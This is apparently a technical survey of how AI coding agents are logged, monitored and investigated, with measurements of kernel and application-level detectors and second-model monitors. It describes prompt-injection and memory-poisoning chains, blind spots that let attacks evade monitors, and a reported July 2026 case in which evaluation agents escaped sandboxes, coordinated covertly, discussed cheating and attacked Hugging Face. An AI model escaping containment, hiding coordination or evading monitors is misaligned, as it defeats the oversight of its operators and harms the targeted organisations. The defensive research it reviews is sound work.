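A gateway also has to identify who made each call. Snowflake records the authenticated user. In an example from Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry* documentation for its gateway, the client supplies the user ID in a header, and the client can supply the trace ID the same way. A compromised client could send someone else's user ID or attach its calls to an unrelated trace.

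In the /etc/passwd case, a gateway would carry the model's proposal to run curl and, in the next request, the result the harness reported, but it would not record the command running. Snowflake lets customers send spans from the harness to the same table, so an investigator can compare them with the gateway's records, but this option is off by default.

Model providers have begun to export their own records. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a trace export in public beta in October 2026 for its Messages API, Managed Agents and software development kits. The export's value to an investigator depends on where the tools run. If the customer's harness runs them, Anthropic receives only the results that the harness sends back. Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent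 workflows* explains that with Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the code and manages the credentials. The customer then has no host to install a kernel monitor on, so the provider's trace may be the only detailed evidence.

Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a similar feature for Agentforce agents, which exports a session's turns, messages, model calls and actions in a single file. An attacker who controls an employee's laptop can't easily change records like these, but investigators depend on what the provider chooses to store and export.

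### How AgentSight links a command to a prompt

AgentSight combines the prompts it reads from the encryption library with kernel events. For the /etc/passwd case, it would work like this:

1. AgentSight's probes copy the agent's messages to and from the model. Responses often arrive in fragments, which AgentSight reassembles.
2. A separate program in the kernel follows process starts and builds a tree of the agent's descendants, including the shell and curl. It discards events from unrelated processes and keeps the descendants' file accesses and connections.
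3. AgentSight matches events to a model response by three signals: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response, and whether the two share arguments such as a file name or web address.
4. A second language model reads the combined trace as a security analyst would. It returns an explanation and a confidence score.

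In the /etc/passwd test, AgentSight captured the chain from the web page to the upload and merged 521 events into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal.

Each matching signal can fail. If a person took ten seconds to approve the curl command, the command would fall outside the time window. If the model's response named only a script, the response would share no arguments with the script's later file accesses. Process descent would still connect these events to the agent, but might not show which model call caused them.

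Zheng and colleagues measured the cost on three tasks with Claude Code, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The largest difference was about four seconds, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much between runs. The results support the claim that the overhead is small, but there were too few runs to support the exact percentages. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports overheads of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% for AgentSight on similar tasks, each run five times.

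There is much less evidence about how well AgentSight detects attacks. Zheng and colleagues report three case studies, only one of which involves an attack. The others concern an agent stuck in a loop and six agents that interfered with one another. These cases show that the method can work, but they can't establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Measuring a false-alarm rate would require many normal runs, including builds that legitimately upload files.

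### When a file carries the attack forward

AgentSight follows only the agent and its descendants, so an attack can evade it by leaving a file for another program. In an example from Bao and colleagues, an agent writes a malicious script and adds it to cron, the Linux scheduler. Up to an hour later, cron runs the script, which gives the attacker remote control of a shell. Cron isn't a descendant of the agent, and the delay is far longer than half a second.

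AgentLoupe, the team's own tool, labels the processes and files that an agent's actions affect. When the agent sends a new prompt to the model, AgentLoupe gives the thread that sent it a numbered label in the kernel. Any process that thread starts inherits the label. If a labelled process writes a file, the label passes to the file, and then to any process that opens or runs it. In the cron case, the label passes from the agent to the script and then to the remote shell, so an investigator can find the model interaction that began the attack.

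The team also tested a memory poisoning attack across two sessions. In the first, an agent wrote a malicious instruction to AGENTS.md, a plain file of standing instructions for coding agents. In the second, another agent read the file and ran the attacker's command in response to an ordinary request. The label gave the two sessions' traces a shared identifier that they would otherwise lack, even though no memory software had logged the write.

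Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would miss both attacks. This follows from its design, but they did not run it on either one. They also did not measure how often AgentLoupe adds a false link or misses a real one. Labeling with AgentLoupe slowed the three tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels for processes and files but doesn't read prompts. It was compared with Langfuse, which collects traces from instrumented applications, in a test where an agent's script wrote and renamed a file that an unrelated monitoring script later read. Agent-Warden recorded the whole chain. Langfuse recorded the agent's own activity but not the later read, because nothing carried Langfuse's trace identifier through the file.

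Agent-Warden succeeded in all 120 runs of this test, 30 for each combination of two versions of the tool and two types of machine. Every run used the same prepared scenario, so the result is repeatable but doesn't show that the tool would catch different attacks. In a separate stress test, the overhead ranged from 0.2% to 3.5%.

Agent-Warden doesn't record files that a program maps directly into memory, or operations through io_uring, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing. Its file labels disappear when the machine restarts, and may disappear when the system runs short of memory, so a poisoned file could have lost its label by the time an agent reads it weeks later.

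### A larger test of both layers

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides much broader evidence from ACE, a dataset of 4,047 agent sessions. Each session includes the transcript, the tool definitions the agent received and a record of kernel events, about 3,500 on average. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, running in a separate container for each session. Most attacks came through tampered MCP servers or hostile text in files, web pages and memory, but some came directly from the user.

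The researchers tested ten detectors, from conventional classifiers to language models. Each received the application record, the kernel record or both. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the average score across the detectors for five of the 12 attack types.

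| Type of attack | Application only | Kernel only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading of credentials | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Silent exfiltration through logging | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Audit-log poisoning | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Injected references in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulation of the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

In silent exfiltration, credentials end up in a log file, but the transcript shows neither the read nor the write. Injected references have the opposite profile because they change only text and cause no distinctive kernel events. Combining the records gave the best average for 11 of the 12 attack types, although some differences were tiny. The result for audit-log poisoning is less certain because it comes from only 11 attack sessions.

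King and colleagues also tested the detectors on attack families missing from their training data. Seven of the ten detectors still performed best with both records, but the highest score, 0.922, came from a small language model that had only kernel evidence.

The design of the test probably favours kernel records. A session counted as an attack only if a predefined sign of it appeared in the evidence, and for 70 of the 141 attack designs that sign consisted only of kernel events. Four of the detectors also received only counts and similar measurements from each layer, without the text that is the application record's main advantage.

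Two other results count against simply installing a general-purpose kernel monitor. Falco, a widely used tool that raises alerts from kernel events, scored only 0.572 with its default rules on the unfamiliar attack families. Its rules were written for servers, where it is unusual for a shell to start dozens of programs, but coding agents do this normally. A detector that did well on Claude Code dropped to 0.662 on a different agent. King and colleagues traced the drop to a count of temporary files, which Claude Code always creates and the other agent often doesn't.

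A security team can't predict the number of false alarms from AUROC alone, because that number depends on the alert threshold and on how rare attacks are. The dataset links events to sessions but not to individual tool calls, so researchers can't use it to test whether an investigator could identify the exact call behind an upload.

### Too many links, and missing ones

An investigator who starts from a suspicious connection in the kernel record works back through the processes and files that could have influenced it. The number of candidates can grow very quickly, which security researchers call *dependency explosion*. If a process has read 200 files before it writes one, any of the 200 could have affected the result, and other processes may have written those files.

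Tracing an action to its cause is especially hard with agents. A coding agent may run for hours and read much of a repository, and Bao and colleagues note that earlier provenance systems treat the whole session as a single node. An upload of /etc/passwd would then link back to everything the agent had read. With application records, an investigator can divide the session into individual model calls, each with a known context, which leaves far fewer possible causes.

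System logs can become unmanageably large even over a short period. For *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues collected system logs from simulated attacks and normal work. One three-minute scenario produced 1,782,760 lines, which preprocessing reduced to 3,189. The team then asked five language models to investigate the logs. Several did well at finding stolen data, but on other tasks the models often reported harmless activity as an attack. They were especially likely to flag unusual names and high-volume activity as suspicious, both of which coding agents routinely produce.

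Missing records can make a tool stop tracing an attack too early. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the security team of a large internet company, found gaps in the logs of 11.4% of cases. In one case, a Python program contacted a malicious address. The program had come from a downloaded archive as a text file, which was renamed and run as a script. The logs had no record of Python opening that script, so a tool that followed only recorded links would stop at harmless system processes.

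SherAgent uses a language model to search for related events when a link is missing. For instance, it can search for a file name that appears in a command line, or broaden the search to the file's folder. It then discards irrelevant branches and keeps the rest in a tree. The comparison below includes three earlier research tools. The success rate is for 175 cases with a discoverable entry point, 125 of which have gaps in the logs.

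| System | Success rate | Nodes analysed | Nodes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepImpact | 28.5% | 199 | 191 |
| ATLAS | 17.7% | 9,389 | 1,918 |
| OCR-APT | 22.3% | 10,292 | 1,168 |
| SherAgent | 92.2% | 136 | 14 |

DepImpact found the entry point in all 50 cases with complete logs and in none of the 125 with gaps, so missing records mattered more than graph size. SherAgent's success rate isn't directly comparable with its performance in daily use, where gaps are much rarer. The company's analysts checked 980 of SherAgent's results from daily use and judged more than 96% correct.

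Better reasoning can't recover every missing record. Li and colleagues attributed 61.8% of SherAgent's errors to logs that the company had deleted at the end of their retention period. SherAgent also named an entry point in two or three of 25 cases where the evidence could not support one. An attacker could make such errors more likely by placing misleading text in a command line, which is easy when an injected instruction controls the agent's commands.

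A language model also needs information about what is normal on a particular machine. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026; not the AgentSight team) examines published reports from OCR-APT. OCR-APT's language model had described standard monitoring commands as reconnaissance, and a routine package backup as an attempt to gain lasting access. It assigned only 3 of 16 known signs of attack to the correct stage on one public dataset, and 3 of 7 on another.

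The team's system, ANCHOR, learns a baseline from normal activity on the monitored machines and compares new evidence with it. It keeps only high-confidence earlier findings, so that one weak guess doesn't distort the rest of the investigation. ANCHOR did better than earlier systems on six datasets, and the baseline contributed most to the quality of its reports. A baseline may be less reliable for an agent, because the same request can lead to different commands on each run. ANCHOR also assumes that the kernel and capture software are trustworthy and that no attacker was active while it learned the baseline.

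In one of SherAgent's cases, Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, started PowerShell, a command shell, which started a suspicious Python process. Even complete process records from the host wouldn't show whether a person or the agent had entered the command. An investigator would need the editor's own record of its tool calls to find out.

### Which record to collect first

The strongest argument for starting with the kernel is that kernel monitoring doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, so it covers scripts, programs without tracing and unregistered agents. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, similarly argues that a tool whose arguments pass inspection can still start processes outside its declared scope, but can't ignore limits that the kernel enforces.

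However, an agent with administrator access could disable a kernel monitor, and Agent-Warden's blind spots show that an agent without such access may still be able to avoid one. In ACE, King and colleagues let each container trace its own processes, a permission that a malicious agent could in principle have used to interfere with the monitor.

It makes sense to start with application records because an investigator can't interpret most agent activity without them. Bao and colleagues point out that whether adding a cron job is harmful depends on the request that led to it. A kernel record of the /etc/passwd upload might be alarming enough to investigate even without the prompt, but the investigator couldn't use it to find the sentence on the web page that caused the upload. Other agents would then keep reading that page.

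Which records to collect first should depend on the agent's tools. An agent that handles email, calendars and payments through remote services does little on the host that a kernel monitor could interpret, so its application records and the services' own logs should come first. An agent with a shell needs kernel records from the start, because one permitted command can do almost anything. If a team can start with only one source for such an agent, the application record is usually better, because it contains at least the command and the text that led to it. The exception is a machine where the team doesn't control the harness or doesn't know which agents are running.

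Teams that collect both application and kernel records should record enough to join them. AgentSight has to infer which records match from timing and arguments, but a harness could record the process ID and start time of every shell command it runs. An investigator could then go directly from a tool call to the matching process in the kernel record, and from there to the files and network connections the command used.

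## Raising alerts while the agent is running

Joined records let an investigator explain an attack afterward, but to interrupt one, software has to evaluate the same records as they arrive. In the RedScalar run, an alert on the key registration would have come three calls before the agent cleared its memory.

How long a check can usefully take depends on where it runs. A check that runs after the model proposes a call and before the harness executes it can stop the call, but the agent has to wait. Checking exported records doesn't slow the agent, but the call may already have done its damage. Some detectors need the whole session, so they can only report an attack after the session ends.

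| Method | Records it needs | Delay | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on one call | Tool name, arguments, user and approval | Very small | Misses harm spread over several calls; flags text that merely mentions a forbidden action |
| Rule on a sequence | The same, plus the order of calls and a shared identifier | Small, but the alert comes only when the pattern is complete | Misses unfamiliar sequences and those split between sessions |
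| Departure from usual behaviour | A history of the agent's calls, preferably with their content | Small per score, though many designs wait for the session to end | Flags new tasks and new tools |
| Provenance policy | The source of each input, the outgoing fields, the destination and any approval | A search of earlier inputs before each sensitive call | Flags legitimate copying; misses data that the agent has reworded |
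| Second model | The user's request and the calls so far, sometimes with results | At least one extra model call per check | Misjudges unusual but authorized steps |

### The argument for monitoring the whole system

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that operators should treat attacks on these applications as a normal part of running them. (This team is separate from those behind AGATE and MemMorph.) They reason that all substantial software has defects and that nobody can formally guarantee a language model's behaviour. Ordinary software faults also tend to have explicit symptoms, whereas the only sign of an attack on a model may be a plausible but wrong action. They therefore want something like endpoint detection and response, in which a security team continuously monitors a company's computers and follows set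 procedures when it finds an intrusion.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider three alternatives useful but insufficient. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, happens at intervals and covers only the attacks the testers think of. Guardrails check individual inputs, outputs or action sequences, but don't check how the stages of a run affect one another. Alignment training can improve a model but can't make it perfect.

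Their own scheme divides an application's work into eight stages and lists signals to log for 14 types of threat. The signals for instructions hidden in retrieved documents include each document's identifier, rank, hash and source. Those for misuse of powerful tools include unusual argument values and calls that need more privileges than the user has. The scheme also tracks how often high-impact actions run without a recorded approval.

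The DNS case supports the paper's main point, since neither step looks harmful on its own. But the paper doesn't build the scheme or measure how many alerts it would raise, and every added signal brings more false alarms. Some signals, such as changes in a model's internal states, are unavailable to a company that uses a closed model. The paper acknowledges this and calls for providers to expose more data. It also draws too sharp a distinction between monitoring and guardrails, because a guardrail can keep track of earlier steps, as AGATE does.

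### Rules on calls and sequences

The simplest rule flags calls with a known tool name or argument, such as any call that registers an SSH key. It is fast and easy to explain to whoever receives the alert. The version of AGATE that Zhang and colleagues tested has six rules that block calls with a known dangerous form, but none of them matches the DNS update.

A rule also has to check the right fields. AGATE originally searched the descriptions and justifications that accompany shell commands, which caused false denials because these fields often repeat text the agent has just read. Limiting the search to fields that send data reduced these denials from four to zero in a repair test.

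*AgentSpy* (2026) tests fixed rules on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, by giving an agent skills that contain malicious instructions. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. The rules caught every case of data theft, destruction, denial of service and malware, and raised no alert in the seven runs where the agent didn't carry out the attack. They missed only attacks that used a backdoor to add a malicious remote, an address for sharing code, to the project's Git settings. The agent never sent code to that address, so it didn't cross a boundary that the rules covered.

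A sequence rule could connect that change with a later upload to the new address. Both records would need to include the address and a shared project identifier, because the upload might happen in another session. Simple counts can also work as sequence rules. For example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest tracking the number of tool calls per user prompt to catch runaway loops. The threshold would have to allow for legitimate jobs that need hundreds of calls.

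### How AGATE follows authority and data

AGATE combines a few such rules with a provenance policy. It checks who authorized an action and whether the action's data may go to its destination. The decision does not use a language model.

The harness determines what AGATE can observe and stop. In DeepSeek Harness, AGATE receives events from the agent's loop and can refuse a call before it runs. In OpenCode, AGATE combines a plug-in's observations with the harness's stored sessions, which contain messages the plug-in misses. The tested version could record a finding but not block the call. In OpenClaw, AGATE reads events from the gateway, and the tests used it only to record findings. The adapter supplies the session, tool and arguments before each call and the result afterwards.

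These hooks don't cover everything. In the 53 scenarios for which the researchers defined the expected steps, AGATE captured 334 of 376 expected events in DeepSeek Harness and 328 in OpenCode. In an OpenClaw test, an effect appeared about 25 seconds after the tool finished, with no corresponding event.

The operator first declares which tools, files and destinations the agent may use. When the harness reports that a person has approved a call, AGATE records a grant for that session and those exact arguments. If the agent changes the recipient of a payment, it needs a new approval. By default, a grant lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. AGATE also keeps a list of recent targets, so a repeated write to the same protected destination can require another review even if the content has changed.

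Text that the agent reads cannot create a grant. In one test, a memory file falsely claimed that the user had approved all refunds indefinitely. No tools had been declared in advance, so AGATE denied the refund call for lack of authorization.

To track data, AGATE stores the path of each file the agent reads, together with fingerprints of 12-character pieces of the file's content, the source and the session. It also labels files the agent writes, so it can relate a later command to a file from an earlier step. Before a call crosses a protected boundary, AGATE searches the outgoing fields for matching text or paths. The store has a fixed size and drops the oldest fingerprints first, so a long run may lose its earliest sources. For supported writes to protected memory files, AGATE saves a draft that an operator must approve before later sessions can use it.

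In the DNS case, AGATE could match the value in the DNS update to the local file and block that value from leaving the trusted domain. But Zhang and colleagues describe this to explain the design, and they ran the attack without AGATE.

### What the AGATE tests measured

The collection of 153 attack-chain records has three parts:

- 76 records come from incidents and studies, including 47 scenarios in which the user directly instructs the agent to do something harmful.
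- 49 records test different ways of delivering an attack. In 23, the text makes the attack apparent, while in 26 the wording is routine and the harm lies in the arrangement of files and steps.
- 28 records fill gaps in the range of attacks covered.

The team ran attack scenarios of one or more steps. Each of the 153 records describes one scenario and whether the agent carried it out or refused, so not every record is a successful attack. The records don't give AGATE's detection rate, because the team used them to study agents without AGATE.

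A separate set of 252 runs, covering 63 scenarios with synthetic data, did include AGATE. Twelve of the scenarios involved business tools such as refunds and email. The targeted call appeared in all 12 on OpenCode, where AGATE only recorded findings, and in two on DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could refuse calls. In one of those two, the call sent a legitimate message to the intended recipient. In the other, AGATE refused a call to delete a mailbox, but the agent then made a call with different arguments that went through.

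This comparison is unreliable evidence for blocking because the instruction that introduced the scenario's content reached the agent on OpenCode but not on DeepSeek Harness. Some attacks may have failed on DeepSeek Harness because the agent never received the text.

Later tests on DeepSeek Harness varied the operator's declarations. Across the 12 scenarios, AGATE issued 28 denials with 22 tools allowed and 19 with no tools allowed; 11 of those 19 were for missing authorization. These counts show which checks intervened, but several denials can come from one attack, and some may have blocked legitimate work.

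The test covered 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, six of which contained at least one denial, for a total of eight denials. The team attributes five to ordinary reuse of file content and two to false matches on file names. The remaining one correctly followed the configured policy. The team did not measure how many tasks failed because of the denials.

The AGATE evaluation also didn't measure the delay that AGATE adds to a running agent. AGATE rebuilt its records from 5,033 stored events in 0.24 seconds, but this was an offline replay, so no call had to wait for a decision. The checks are probably much faster than a model call, but a company would have to measure the delay in its own harness.

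### Detectors that learn from earlier runs

A behavioural detector learns what an agent's runs normally look like and flags departures. Some train only on normal runs, while others also train on known attacks. Both must handle changes in the agent's tasks and tools.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tests detectors trained on labelled sessions. A detector given only tool names, response lengths and a number computed from the arguments reached an AUROC of 0.640 on unfamiliar tasks, not far above chance. Adding the content of arguments and responses raised this to 0.891, and a simpler type of classifier reached 0.975. Capturing content can therefore help with detection as well as later investigation.

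Using the same tasks in training and testing made the detectors look better than they were. When Zavrak split the sessions at random, the score without content rose from 0.640 to 0.898, because the detector could learn which tools belonged to which task. Even the results on new tasks may be too high, because the normal sessions came from eight models while the attacked sessions all targeted one, so a detector could partly be recognizing that model's style. These detectors also classify a session only after it ends.

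In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained a small neural network to detect hijacked agents from sequences of tool calls, then hid the tool names during testing to simulate unfamiliar tools. With every name hidden, the network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674. At its original threshold, the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A simpler detector that ignored tool names kept an AUROC of 0.830.

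The network lost its advantage when roughly half the calls used unfamiliar tools. A company could reach that point by connecting an agent to a few new MCP servers. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept false alarms between 5.3% and 7.0%, but the AUROC still fell to 0.794 when all the names were hidden. A security team should therefore retest a detector whenever the agent gets new tools, just as it retests rules when field names change.

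The detectors did even worse on a different benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues trained several on synthetic agent runs from AgentDrift and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, and none did better than chance. A text-based detector trained on AgentDojo itself scored 0.996 on new user tasks. But five fixed attack phrases appeared in almost every successful attack and in no normal run, so the detector may have learned those phrases and little about how a hijacked agent behaves.

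King and colleagues found better transfer between agents. One detector's score fell to 0.662 on a second agent, but three others scored between 0.842 and 0.998. That test used attack families the detectors had already encountered, and the same team created both sets of sessions. Both conditions probably made transfer easier than it would be to an unrelated benchmark.

### Using a second model

A monitor can instead ask a language model whether each action serves the user's request. For each new action, Meta's AlignmentCheck gives a model the request and the earlier steps, and asks whether the action serves some goal other than the user's. The prompt includes tool names and arguments but leaves out tool results, so the monitor doesn't read the page or email that contained the injection.

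Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck without training it on AgentDojo or AgentDrift. On AgentDojo, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Meta had previously evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so these scores may be somewhat inflated. The monitor also depended on informative tool names. When the researchers hid the names in AgentDrift, the Llama version's score fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

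Examples of attacks can improve a model's judgment. In the ACE tests, King and colleagues gave three open models examples from attack families other than the one being tested. The examples raised the models' scores by 8.2 to 20.9 percentage points when the models had both application and kernel records.

AlignmentCheck queries a model at every step. If an agent made 50 tool calls and each check took two seconds, the checks would add 100 seconds to the run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest using fast rules first and sending only risky or ambiguous cases to a model. This would reduce the delay, but the model would never examine an attack that the rules classified as safe. Their paper doesn't measure the delay, and Abbasi and colleagues ran the monitor on finished recordings, so neither gives a figure for live use.

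Like AgentTracer, a monitor that relies on the user's request can miss a malicious user, so it needs the operator's rules as well.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a log contains 3 malicious calls and 9,000 normal ones, and a detector catches all three. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the normal calls, it raises 90 false alerts, so 3 of the 93 alerts (about 3%) are real. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, it raises 9 false alerts, and 3 of the 12 alerts (25%) are real.

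Precision here is the share of alerts that are real. If π is the share of calls that are malicious, T the share of malicious calls that the detector catches, and F the share of normal calls that it wrongly flags, then:

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

When π is very small, even a low F can be the main limit on precision. In this example, the detector already catches every attack, so its precision can improve only if it raises fewer false alarms.

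In the 11 earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets that also included normal samples. None of the studies tested how results changed when attacks were rarer. In their own calculations, Abbasi and colleagues assume that 2% of sessions contain a successful attack, which is still far more than in the example above.

| Detector and benchmark | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts that are real |
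|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and behaviour, AgentDrift | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Call-sequence network, AgentDrift | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, AgentDrift | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude, AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude, AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

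Even with the best result in the table, about two in three alerts are false. The two AlignmentCheck versions have nearly the same AUROC on AgentDojo, but the Claude version's alerts are more than three times as likely to be real. It loses that advantage on AgentDrift, so a team can't assume that a result from one set of tasks will apply to its own tasks.

A detector's precision depends as much on the type of normal work as on the amount. AgentDrift includes harmless sessions that resemble attacks. The detector in the first row would have a precision of 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A company whose agents often handle credentials or change permissions should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

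### Grouping calls into chains

Grouping calls by user request can make the same detector much more useful. Suppose the 9,000 normal calls belong to 1,800 requests, five calls each, and the three malicious calls all follow one other request. The detector still wrongly flags 1% of normal calls, but the system raises an alert only when the detector flags at least two calls under the same request.

If errors are independent, the chance of two or more errors in a group of five normal calls is about 0.1%. That gives roughly two false alerts instead of 90 across the 1,800 requests. The three malicious calls produce one real alert, so about a third of the alerts are real.

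Real errors are rarely independent, because one unusual but legitimate task, such as replacing all of a company's access keys, could trigger several alerts at once. The two-call requirement would also miss an attack that needs only one harmful call, so actions such as registering an SSH key still need their own rules.

A system can group calls more precisely if it has a record of how they are connected. If an agent reads an outside web page and then registers a key the user didn't request, that is stronger evidence than two unrelated oddities in the same run. The analyst can also review the page, the key and the user's request as one case instead of opening several alerts.

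Some attacks are spread over many requests and sessions. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes how a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organizations. The attackers split the operation into small technical tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

A request to scan a server or check whether a login works can be part of legitimate security testing. A monitor that judged each request separately would have to let most of these through or flag a lot of legitimate work. Models may not refuse such requests either. In the AGATE study, agents refused in 24 of 46 runs where the text made the attack apparent, but in only 9 of 52 where the wording was routine. Zhang and colleagues warn that the two groups of runs used different scenarios, so wording may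 not explain the whole difference.

Linking the sessions would give a monitor more evidence to judge. A scan of one organization's servers, followed by login attempts there and then a search through its data, forms a recognizable sequence even if each part has its own trace ID. To find it, the monitor needs each session's records to include the customer account, the target system and an identifier for any credential. In a campaign like this one, the attackers control the user's side, so the model provider may be the only defender able to link the sessions.

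## Missing, ambiguous and false records: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' work but did not connect them to the intrusion until July 20, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran them in separate sandboxes that should have isolated them from the internet and from one another. They could fetch software packages from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package repository, and they found ways to use it as a message board and a route to the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents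 on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI.

### Warnings that OpenAI already had

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents left notes for one another in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet; an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
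| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for open network services | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed an Artifactory outage caused by heavy agent traffic | Responders found that agents had administrator-level control, and OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
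| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face shut them out and disclosed the intrusion on July 16 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company | The two companies compared evidence and linked their investigations |

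The June 27 alert came two weeks before the intrusion. The responders established that agents in an evaluation were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. But when OpenAI repaired Artifactory on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. The repairs blocked the vulnerability the agents had used and removed a shared credential. Agents set up a new message board on July 8, the day after the evaluations resumed.

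OpenAI had recorded the activity and its staff had read the record, but the finding didn't reach the people who could have acted on it, so more logging would not have solved this problem. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Much of the agents' written reasoning also went unread. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but had concentrated this monitoring on internal coding work rather than research runs like these. The agents openly discussed cheating, stolen credentials and the attack itself in the transcripts, but OpenAI searched them for this behaviour only after the incident.

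The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the containers the agents worked in had been reset, and an unknown number ended too early. At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but they had to infer this from the timing because they had no record of why each run ended.

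These gaps made the attack harder to reconstruct, but they don't explain why OpenAI took so long to detect it. Even an incomplete set of transcripts included discussions of Hugging Face by hundreds of agents.

### Three reconstructions of one attack

Hugging Face began with no access to the agents' prompts or reasoning. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts linked several signals and flagged the break-in. The company then tried to analyse the attacker's log with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

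Most of this log came from outside Hugging Face's own systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of the company's later technical timeline, titled *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* according to Willison (2026). The agents had taken over a code-testing sandbox that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and attacked Hugging Face from there. While Hugging Face was shutting them out, it recovered some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. It used these logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, and compared them with records from its own servers and API. About 44% of the actions took place on July 11, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

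Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' actions failed, so the number of actions is a poor measure of the damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that every destructive call the agents made to a cloud service used a setting that only simulates the action. An investigator who had the names of the calls but not their arguments could have mistaken these simulations for an attempt to destroy Hugging Face's systems.

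OpenAI had the transcripts, its infrastructure logs and the stored contents of Artifactory, so it could determine which evaluation runs and models were involved. But its first alert on July 19 concerned its own systems and showed no link to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection through stolen credentials it found the next day. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its evidence also included the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account where the agents had stored their files. The two companies had to compare their evidence to identify the attacker with confidence.

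Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, spending six days on OpenAI's premises. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning and a copy of the main message board, which held about 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files. The files were split into so many pieces that the board had 1.2 million relevant entries. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the team had to estimate when each one happened.

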